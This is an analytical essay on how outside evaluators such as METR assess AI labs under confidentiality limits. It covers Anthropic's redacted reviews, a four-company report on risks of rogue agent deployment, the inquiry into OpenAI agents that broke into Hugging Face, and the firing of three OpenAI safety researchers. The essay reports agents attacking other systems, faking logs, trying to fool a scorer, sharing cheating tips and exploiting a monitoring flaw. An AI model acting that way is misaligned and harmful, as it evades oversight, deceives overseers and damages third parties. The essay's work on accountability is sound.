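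In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of a separate project that had started before that announcement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

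Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is close to Bostrom's argument about openness, and here too it is impossible to tell from the redactions alone whether the company acted mainly to protect the public or its own lead.

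Anthropic did not use its rights to suppress unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a statement Anthropic would have had a reason to remove if it mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

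METR could also tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. Both November documents open with a redaction summary, in which the evaluator states whether anything important to its conclusions was removed. METR had also used these summaries in its exercise with four companies earlier in the year. The assessment also includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Such a table partly solves the problem of omissions, because it also covers evidence that Anthropic never put into a risk report.

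However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A single reviewer can reliably confirm that a number is below a limit, but when the evidence is ambiguous, other experts might reach a different conclusion, and here they could not see the evidence. METR acknowledged in its summary, as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal for such important questions.

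### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR, decided which documents to share at the start and could have ended the arrangement. METR does not accept payment for its reviews and relies on donations. But Scripps News notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A reviewer that depends on such access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not been silenced, but we can't tell from them whether it softened any of its findings.

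The right to veto a review is more worrying than the right to redact one, because the public might never learn that a vetoed review existed. Anthropic reduced this problem for the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked what had happened if Anthropic had vetoed it. METR wrote in both reviews that it wanted future companies to have control only over redactions.

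The terms announced in October 2026 appear to narrow what Anthropic can redact. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. A short list of permitted subjects is easier to police than the right to redact anything non-public, which Anthropic had in the November assessment. "Privileged information" usually means confidential communications with lawyers, so redactions in this category could still protect the company from liability.

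Anthropic has also updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Webull reports that the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in public risk reports and allows several outside reviewers to divide the unredacted text among them. More reviewers would make the public less dependent on METR's judgment. But if each reads only part of the text, they might all miss a conflict between a reassuring claim in one part and a test result in another.

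Someone other than the company's managers could also choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report and argues that it should next time. For the review to cover omissions as well as redactions, the Trust would have to secure the reviewer access to the company's underlying records and staff, because a reviewer who receives only the finished report can judge only what Anthropic decided to write.

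## One public report on four companies: METR's Frontier Risk Report

A report on several companies can publish a sensitive fact without naming the company it concerns, while a report on one company can protect that fact only by leaving it out. METR tried anonymizing facts this way in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have kept it going against a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

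### From the questionnaire to the public report

METR first negotiated agreements with the companies, which took part voluntarily. According to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR produced a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four.

The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

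Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who led the project, describes the questionnaire behind much of this information in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in English or in "neuralese," an internal code that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have raised questions nobody had thought of. A list of redactions would not show these gaps, because it would not cover information METR could not request.

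The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, only a few people at METR could see or discuss all the material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Many new considerations came up once the companies had finished their redactions and Cotra's team could talk to more of its peers, so confidentiality had kept useful criticism from METR as well as evidence from the public.

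The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but the public report did not need their approval. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor corrections and additions in response. Companies had more control under METR's earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from one such report, on OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

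The public report appeared about nine weeks after the assessment ended. Much of that time may have gone into writing it, but METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so the findings were already becoming outdated by publication.

### What the pooled data could show

All four companies told METR that they did not use designs that let a model think in neuralese instead of words. This matters because software that monitors a model's reasoning works best if the model has to reason in words. The four matching answers supported a general claim about leading models, which one company's answer could not have done. They also meant that METR had no need to hide which company gave which answer.

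METR also combined incidents that companies had reported to it privately with incidents from public documents. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Those caveats presumably concerned things METR did not know, and the pilot did less to address the problem that readers cannot check some of what METR knows.

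### Anonymous answers

Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. Anonymizing distorts a shared estimate of risk much less than redacting does. Suppose four companies have safety scores of 20, 60, 70 and 90. If the weakest withholds its score, the other three average 73. If all four scores appear without names, readers get the correct average of 60 and can also see the 20. The lowest score is probably the most important when one careless company could endanger everyone.

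Anonymity also weakens the reasons for secrecy. A company is unlikely to lose customers or be sued over a bad result that nobody can trace to it, so it has little reason to hide one to protect itself. Anonymity does less to weaken the competitive reason, because rivals can still learn from the news that an unnamed leading company has made a certain training method work.

Anthropic's experience shows why a company might want anonymity. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company looking for weaknesses in its monitoring, and METR published findings that named the company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from a careers advice nonprofit, warned viewers not to conclude that Anthropic was uniquely vulnerable, because it was the first company to invite such a test. Without that warning, viewers might have held Anthropic's openness against it.

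Anonymity prevents outsiders from acting on what they learn. If they know only that one of four companies leaves some of its agents unmonitored, each company has a 25% chance of being that one. A customer cannot avoid the company, a regulator does not know which company to contact, and three companies fall under suspicion for something they did not do. Those three could clear themselves by publishing their own answers, but that would expose the fourth. Anonymity in such a small group therefore depends on the companies keeping their answers private. It also protects a company less from its rivals than from the public, since each rival knows its own answer and has only three others to suspect.

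Anonymity can also obscure which models METR tested. 80,000 Hours points out that METR does not say whether Claude Mythos Preview was among them. Readers might guess that it was, since the companies shared their most capable internal models, but they cannot be sure that METR's conclusion covers Mythos, which Anthropic soon afterwards judged too dangerous for general release.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. This probably made companies more willing to take part, especially any that expected to come last. But companies got little credit for good safeguards, and one with poor safeguards could get as much credit for taking part as any other.

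### Leaving without a trace

Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved some of its non-public information for publication. The report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether METR never asked a company that isn't named or whether that company took part for weeks and then left.

Companies that leave can hide among companies that METR never invited, just as managers with bad news hide among those with no news in the economist Ronald Dye's model. If METR invites half of all developers at random, publishes the score of each one that stays, and scores again run evenly from 0 to 100, the calculation is the same as in the earlier example where half of developers had a valid reason for silence. Invited companies with scores below about 41 leave, and the ones that stay average 71, although the true average is 50.

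The timing of the exit right makes this worse. METR wrote its private reports before the companies approved anything, so a company could learn what METR thought of it and then decide whether to stay. If the right to leave had ended before testing began, companies would have decided knowing much less about their results, and any departures would have biased the report less.

Companies in the pilot had less reason to leave than those in the example, because they could redact or anonymize bad news instead. METR could also reduce the problem by publishing how many companies began and how many finished. If it reported that five began and four finished, readers would know that the results might be skewed, and METR wouldn't have to name the company that left. But with so few leading AI developers, journalists might soon work out which one it was.

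### Unmarked redactions and dropped claims

METR wrote in its redaction summary statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR decided what was important enough to mention, and acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. A number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Unlike Anthropic's own risk reports, the *Frontier Risk Report* does not show everywhere that text is missing, so readers cannot count the removals. The statement also covers only METR's conclusions, so someone with a different question, such as which monitoring methods work best, cannot tell whether the missing details would have answered it.

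METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It attributes such choices partly to its need for good relationships with the companies. Dropping weak claims is normal in careful research, but METR describes doing so only for unflattering ones. If it kept equally weak flattering claims, the report is biased in the companies' favor.

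The companies' right to withdraw silently probably strengthened their position in arguments over redactions. These arguments took place before a company had approved its information, so a company that disliked METR's objections could still withdraw. METR would then have lost the company's data and been unable to tell the public why. An evaluator in that position has good reason to object only to the redactions that matter most.

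### An evaluator that needs access

METR stands by its conclusions. It calls the pilot an excellent step toward assessments that others could repeat, and says the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier projects had. It also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public can see.

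A reader who commented on METR's summary was less forgiving and wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This criticism is largely right about who had the stronger bargaining position. But the evidence for it came from a footnote in which METR listed its concessions, and an evaluator that cared only about pleasing the companies would hardly have disclosed them.

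METR has tried to make itself financially independent of AI companies. It refuses payment from them and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. A company therefore cannot cut METR's funding, but it can withdraw access, without which METR could not have run the pilot.

Government evaluators have a similar problem. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Hashim argues that such testing has limited use if evaluators cannot check whether a model is safe to release and the company does not have to listen to them.

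In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their methods and as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that this would let other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. In the pilot, anonymity and unmarked redactions limited how well anyone could judge METR this way.

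The most complete solution is to let outsiders see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see, except customer data and a few other secrets. Evaluators would no longer have to justify each question in advance, and companies could not choose which facts to release. Cotra would welcome this but concedes that it would essentially wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. She thinks a more limited system built on outside auditors is more likely, and METR's pilot was an early attempt at one.

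### No second round so far

When METR published the report in May, it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By December 5, it had not published a second report covering several companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two past exercises, the pilot and the study of Anthropic that ran from August to October. A second round may still happen, but there are no new terms yet to compare with the pilot's.

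METR's recent work on single companies suggests how the terms could change. In its study of Anthropic, METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on what the company had redacted. METR also published an unflattering finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

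However, Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether progress will keep speeding up. METR might have been able to publish part of that analysis in a report on four companies without naming the company it came from, which was impossible in a report on Anthropic alone.

Anthropic's October agreement to give METR employee-like access goes further than the pilot. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the nature of any removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can therefore learn of problems it would not have known to ask about in a questionnaire. Because Anthropic announced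 the arrangement publicly, it would also be harder for the company to withdraw unnoticed.

So far, METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish their results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund another embedded evaluator's work, that of the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture depends on Anthropic for income as well as access. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

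## The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's study examined what AI agents inside four companies might do. In July 2026, two months after METR published it, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved, and the three published their findings on August 26.

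### The terms

The day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR had proposed how companies should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or closely reviewing it. The investigators would ask how the behavior arose in training and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. They might also remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model differed. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

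The OpenAI inquiry was of the narrower kind:

| What METR proposed | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased model behind nearly all the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged |
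| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behavior were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

As usual, METR took no payment, but its analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Security is a plausible reason for restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company. The interviews depended on staff feeling free to speak, and this concern became more pressing in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

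OpenAI gave METR more access as the inquiry went on. It originally offered two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and supplied a much broader set of transcripts. The researchers then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, but the check made the researchers less dependent on its choice of transcripts.

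OpenAI also set the date range, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The range excluded earlier incidents during training and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until July 19. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That is a sensible cutoff for a study of the attack, but it left doubts about the evidence from before it. Many of the agents aimed to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control over the system that stored those messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered them, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from after July 13.

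Three people could not have read the material in six days. METR writes that transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would fill about two million pages. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not plainly call this malicious or deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied elsewhere.

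Hugging Face had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*, Hugging Face analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that was not involved in the attack. METR could have gotten a second opinion from an open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines, without any transcript leaving OpenAI.

### What OpenAI removed

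The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. METR marked redactions in the text, using wording agreed with OpenAI, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's feedback. Readers cannot see these edits, although a change of emphasis can affect their judgment as much as a missing number.

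The label "IP" covers redactions with different effects. The best known is the limit of thirty passages of raw reasoning, which led METR to paraphrase others. METR put its paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Readers lose the agents' tone, since several paraphrases begin with "Excitement" in place of the agent's own words. More importantly, readers cannot check METR's interpretation, and the original wording would help most in the passages METR found unclear.

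Competition explains the thirty-passage limit on METR's quotations better than security or embarrassment does, though rivals would probably have learned little more from a thirty-first short passage. Security is a weak explanation because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quoted at least a dozen passages of raw reasoning on the same day, some from the moments when the attack succeeded. Embarrassment is also a weak explanation because the passages METR could quote include agents planning to fake evidence.

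OpenAI also removed some quantities, such as the size of the agents' budget, which the messages reproduced by METR give only as "large budget". A rival could use the original figures to work out how long OpenAI's models keep making progress on a hard problem and what OpenAI spends on testing them. An attacker might also use them to estimate roughly what a similar operation would cost, which is a weak security reason for removing them.

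OpenAI writes that the agents driving the incident used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort," and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more, but it doesn't say how much they used. Another developer that wanted to limit its agents' reasoning effort would need to know roughly how much is too much. OpenAI could have given a range, or a multiple of what its public products allow, without publishing the exact figures.

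Redacting an agent's name does the least damage. One agent that organized much of the others' work gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE, and METR replaced the rest with "[big]." The agent had introduced itself to the others by mentioning its large remaining budget, so the missing part was probably a number that revealed the budget. METR uses the replacement consistently, so readers can still follow what the agent did.

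In the most serious redaction, marked only by a bracketed sentence, OpenAI removed "some context" about how the unreleased model was trained and used. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built the model to misbehave or to comply with every request, so readers want to know what made it behave this way and whether models that the public uses have a similar history. OpenAI partly answers this in its post, reporting that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training rewarded it. The company was evidently willing to admit that its training had played a part, but not to describe the method, which is what a rival would most want to copy. It could have said whether it uses the same method for its public models. METR could not investigate whether the unreleased model might influence the public models indirectly, for example by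 producing training data, because that was out of scope.

METR also withheld the names of some outside services that appeared in the transcripts, this time without citing intellectual property. It explains one of these omissions by saying that nobody had yet publicly linked the services to the incident. Security is a good reason to withhold a service's name while the service still has a hole that others could use, but not once the hole is fixed. Meanwhile, the service's customers don't know that they may have been affected. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. In September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count from outside researchers.

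### Three accounts of one event

Hugging Face published the first full account, on July 29. It could see what the agents did on its systems, about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, but not why they did it. Willison describes its report as extremely detailed and almost a crash course in modern security. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report contains lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's 37-page technical report is slightly longer than Hugging Face's but has no code and omits the agents' prompt. METR's 91-page report describes the prompt's main instruction, which was to use only one specified flaw in the target software.

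Within three weeks, Hugging Face had published more technical detail about the attack than OpenAI, the company responsible for it. This makes it harder for OpenAI to cite security as a reason for being vague about the attack, though it may have had better reasons to be vague about weaknesses in its own network. Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to be thorough, because after a break-in a platform has to convince its customers that it understands what happened.

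Only OpenAI's account covers the whole period from May to July 19, and parts of it are unflattering. An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident on July 5 did not realize how significant this was. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data, three days before it found that its own agents were responsible. A company concerned only with its reputation would probably have left these facts out. However, METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside METR's scope. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident, but they were advising the company rather than reporting to the public.

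The two August reports do not quite match. OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that an agent found and shared, whereas METR mentions two that worked. Both figures could be right if they refer to different things, but readers cannot tell whether they do. The reports also use different names for the unreleased model.

A more important difference concerns the agents' motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions to the test a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents could already produce the correct answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they mainly wanted to learn how it worked so they could fool it. OpenAI describes this belief too, but gives it less weight. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better could stop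 agents that want them, but agents that expect an inspection have a reason to tamper with the evidence.

### Was the inquiry independent?

METR could not examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. That exclusion proved important less than two weeks after the reports came out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents had used an obscure programming site for about two months to swap tips on cheating, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had refused to answer.

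Neither security nor competition explains this silence well, because the edits were on a public website. OpenAI's explanation was that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and it promised to publish its own framework. It had also sent a report to the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. A missing standard may explain why a company doesn't volunteer information, but it is a poor reason for refusing to answer a direct question from members of Congress. METR's report did contain a hint, in a footnote relaying statements by several researchers that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

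Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation where the wreckage has already been destroyed and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is partly unfair, because OpenAI kept extensive records of the attack on Hugging Face. It did erase the agents' earlier messages when it rebuilt a system in early July, but that was before the attack. Wildeford understated the shortage of time, however, since the transcripts ran to far more than thousands of pages. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope."

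David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised the familiar objection that METR depends on the companies for access. He told Nolan that he wanted dozens of people from organizations with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed.

METR stands by its conclusions, though it had already admitted that the fear of deterring future invitations influenced its judgment calls. The fear is reasonable, because OpenAI didn't have to allow an outside investigation. METR also praised the company for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request. But if investigators soften their judgments to protect future access, the companies most likely to refuse an investigation can expect the gentlest treatment. Neither METR nor its critics can fix this problem as long as investigations are voluntary.

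### How air-accident investigators handle trade secrets

Airlines and aircraft makers cannot choose whether the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, will look into a crash. Federal law also gives the Board, and not the company, the final say over much of what the public learns. Its records are open to anyone who asks, with some exceptions. For trade secrets, section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code sets out a procedure:

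1. The Board notifies the company that it is considering disclosure.
2. The company can object in writing, or orally in a closed session.
3. The Board may then publish the information to protect health and safety.

The Board can skip the first two steps if the delay would endanger people. In 2024, Congress extended the rule, which had covered trade secrets, to other confidential business information, as the current text in PolicyRisk's *Disclosure, Availability, and Use of Information* shows. When the Board discloses such information, it must still do so in a way designed to preserve confidentiality.

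Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have explained privately to an official body why the agents' budgets should stay secret. The body would have weighed that explanation against how useful the budgets would be to other developers. It might well have agreed to keep the exact numbers secret and published a range instead.

The law on cockpit recordings offers a model for handling an AI's raw reasoning, since both are private records of the thinking that preceded an accident. The Board may not publish the recordings, but it must publish every part of a transcript that it considers relevant to the accident, with no limit on the number of passages. It must do this either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.

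The law also addresses METR's worry about discouraging cooperation. The Board may not release safety information that companies have volunteered outside an accident investigation if it finds that disclosure would discourage them from volunteering more. Companies can therefore report minor problems in confidence, but they cannot use that confidentiality to limit an investigation after a crash. METR has to rely on companies' goodwill both for voluntary reports and for investigations.

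The comparison with aviation is weaker for security. A full account of an AI break-in could contain instructions for repeating it, whereas publishing the design of a faulty aircraft part rarely helps anyone cause another crash. An investigator of AI incidents would need a separate rule for such details, perhaps one that delays publication until the affected companies have fixed the flaws.

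## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face break-in five weeks earlier. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry, and Balesni says he also helped investigate the break-in.

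On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. At the end of the month, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days later. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who support AI whistleblowers, point out this sequence in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and see it as hypocritical. But a company that is about to give outsiders more access also has more reason to control what its staff tell them.

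### Two accounts

The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leadership on October 8, and the company replied the next day. In the reply, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it forgives good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

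Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable. According to Scripps News, the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, and says the company dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

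Wang says she still had access to an executive's email inbox from earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also deny being the source of a news article about OpenAI's work on AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

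Parts of the two accounts could both be true. Korbak may have thought a conversation with METR was part of his job while OpenAI considered it a breach, especially if the rules were less clear than the company says. The accounts conflict over whether the researchers' safety advocacy contributed to their dismissal, and the public evidence does not settle that.

### What remains secret

OpenAI has not said what information the three researchers mishandled or which rule they broke. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt.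 Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who discuss sensitive subjects often use them to limit what a stolen phone would reveal. But once the messages are gone, it is harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one.

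Security justifies not publishing details of OpenAI's infrastructure, but it does not explain why the company would withhold the particulars from the people it accused, since they already know whatever they shared. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told them about the additional breach. If it did not, fear of a lawsuit is a more likely explanation than security, because a written reason can become evidence. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which reasonably explains its public silence.

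OpenAI could disclose its rule more easily than its evidence about the three researchers. The letter asks the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." Such a statement would reveal nothing about the researchers and would hardly help an attacker or a rival.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Their letter gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer.

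### What evaluators lose when staff keep quiet

Staff can tell an evaluator which records exist and which official descriptions are out of date. For example, OpenAI researchers told METR that the agents' improvised message boards were not new.

The House Democrats' letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An evaluator who heard about this exchange from staff would know to ask which tests had run without proper monitoring. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

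A vague rule can prevent such conversations even if the company would have allowed them. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in pay and shares if dismissed, and thinks talking to an evaluator about a failed test carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The expected cost to the employee is 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A clear rule permitting the conversation removes most of that cost.

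Nothing marks the resulting gap in the evidence, just as nothing marks the facts a company leaves out of a risk report. The gap may also favor the company. An evaluator could hear mostly good news, because employees feel safe praising a safeguard, while describing how it failed might look like a breach of confidentiality.

The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They may well be right, but they had already left the company and were parties to the dispute. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly. Fear would explain their silence, but so would ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal.

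### The case for strict rules

An employee who shares information informally has to judge alone what is sensitive, and may not know what the recipient could combine it with. A description of OpenAI's infrastructure could help an intruder find the systems that store its models, and could help a rival learn how OpenAI runs large training jobs. If the Bloomberg report is right, the company may have had security and competitive reasons to object.

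Attackers can also target conversations among staff. *OpenAI open to federal safety testing* mentions a breach in April 2023 that exposed internal discussions among OpenAI's researchers and other employees. A company has much less control over the security of chats on personal phones than over that of its own messaging systems.

OpenAI took many more precautions when it formally invited evaluators. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI had a security reason to control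 information about the flaw until it had repaired the system, and informal conversations about the same work could have defeated its precautions.

The formal route also limited what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Staff who see important findings withheld in this way may be more tempted to talk outside official channels.

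Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, takes a position between the two sides. In comments quoted by Nolan, he says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and that the law probably should not protect them. He adds that this does not make the dismissals right, and that he would need to know what the researchers shared before judging them. A practical argument for his view of the law is that any group can call itself a safety organization and an employer cannot check how well each one guards secrets, though this is a reason for strict rules rather than unclear ones.

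### Exit agreements and the right to warn

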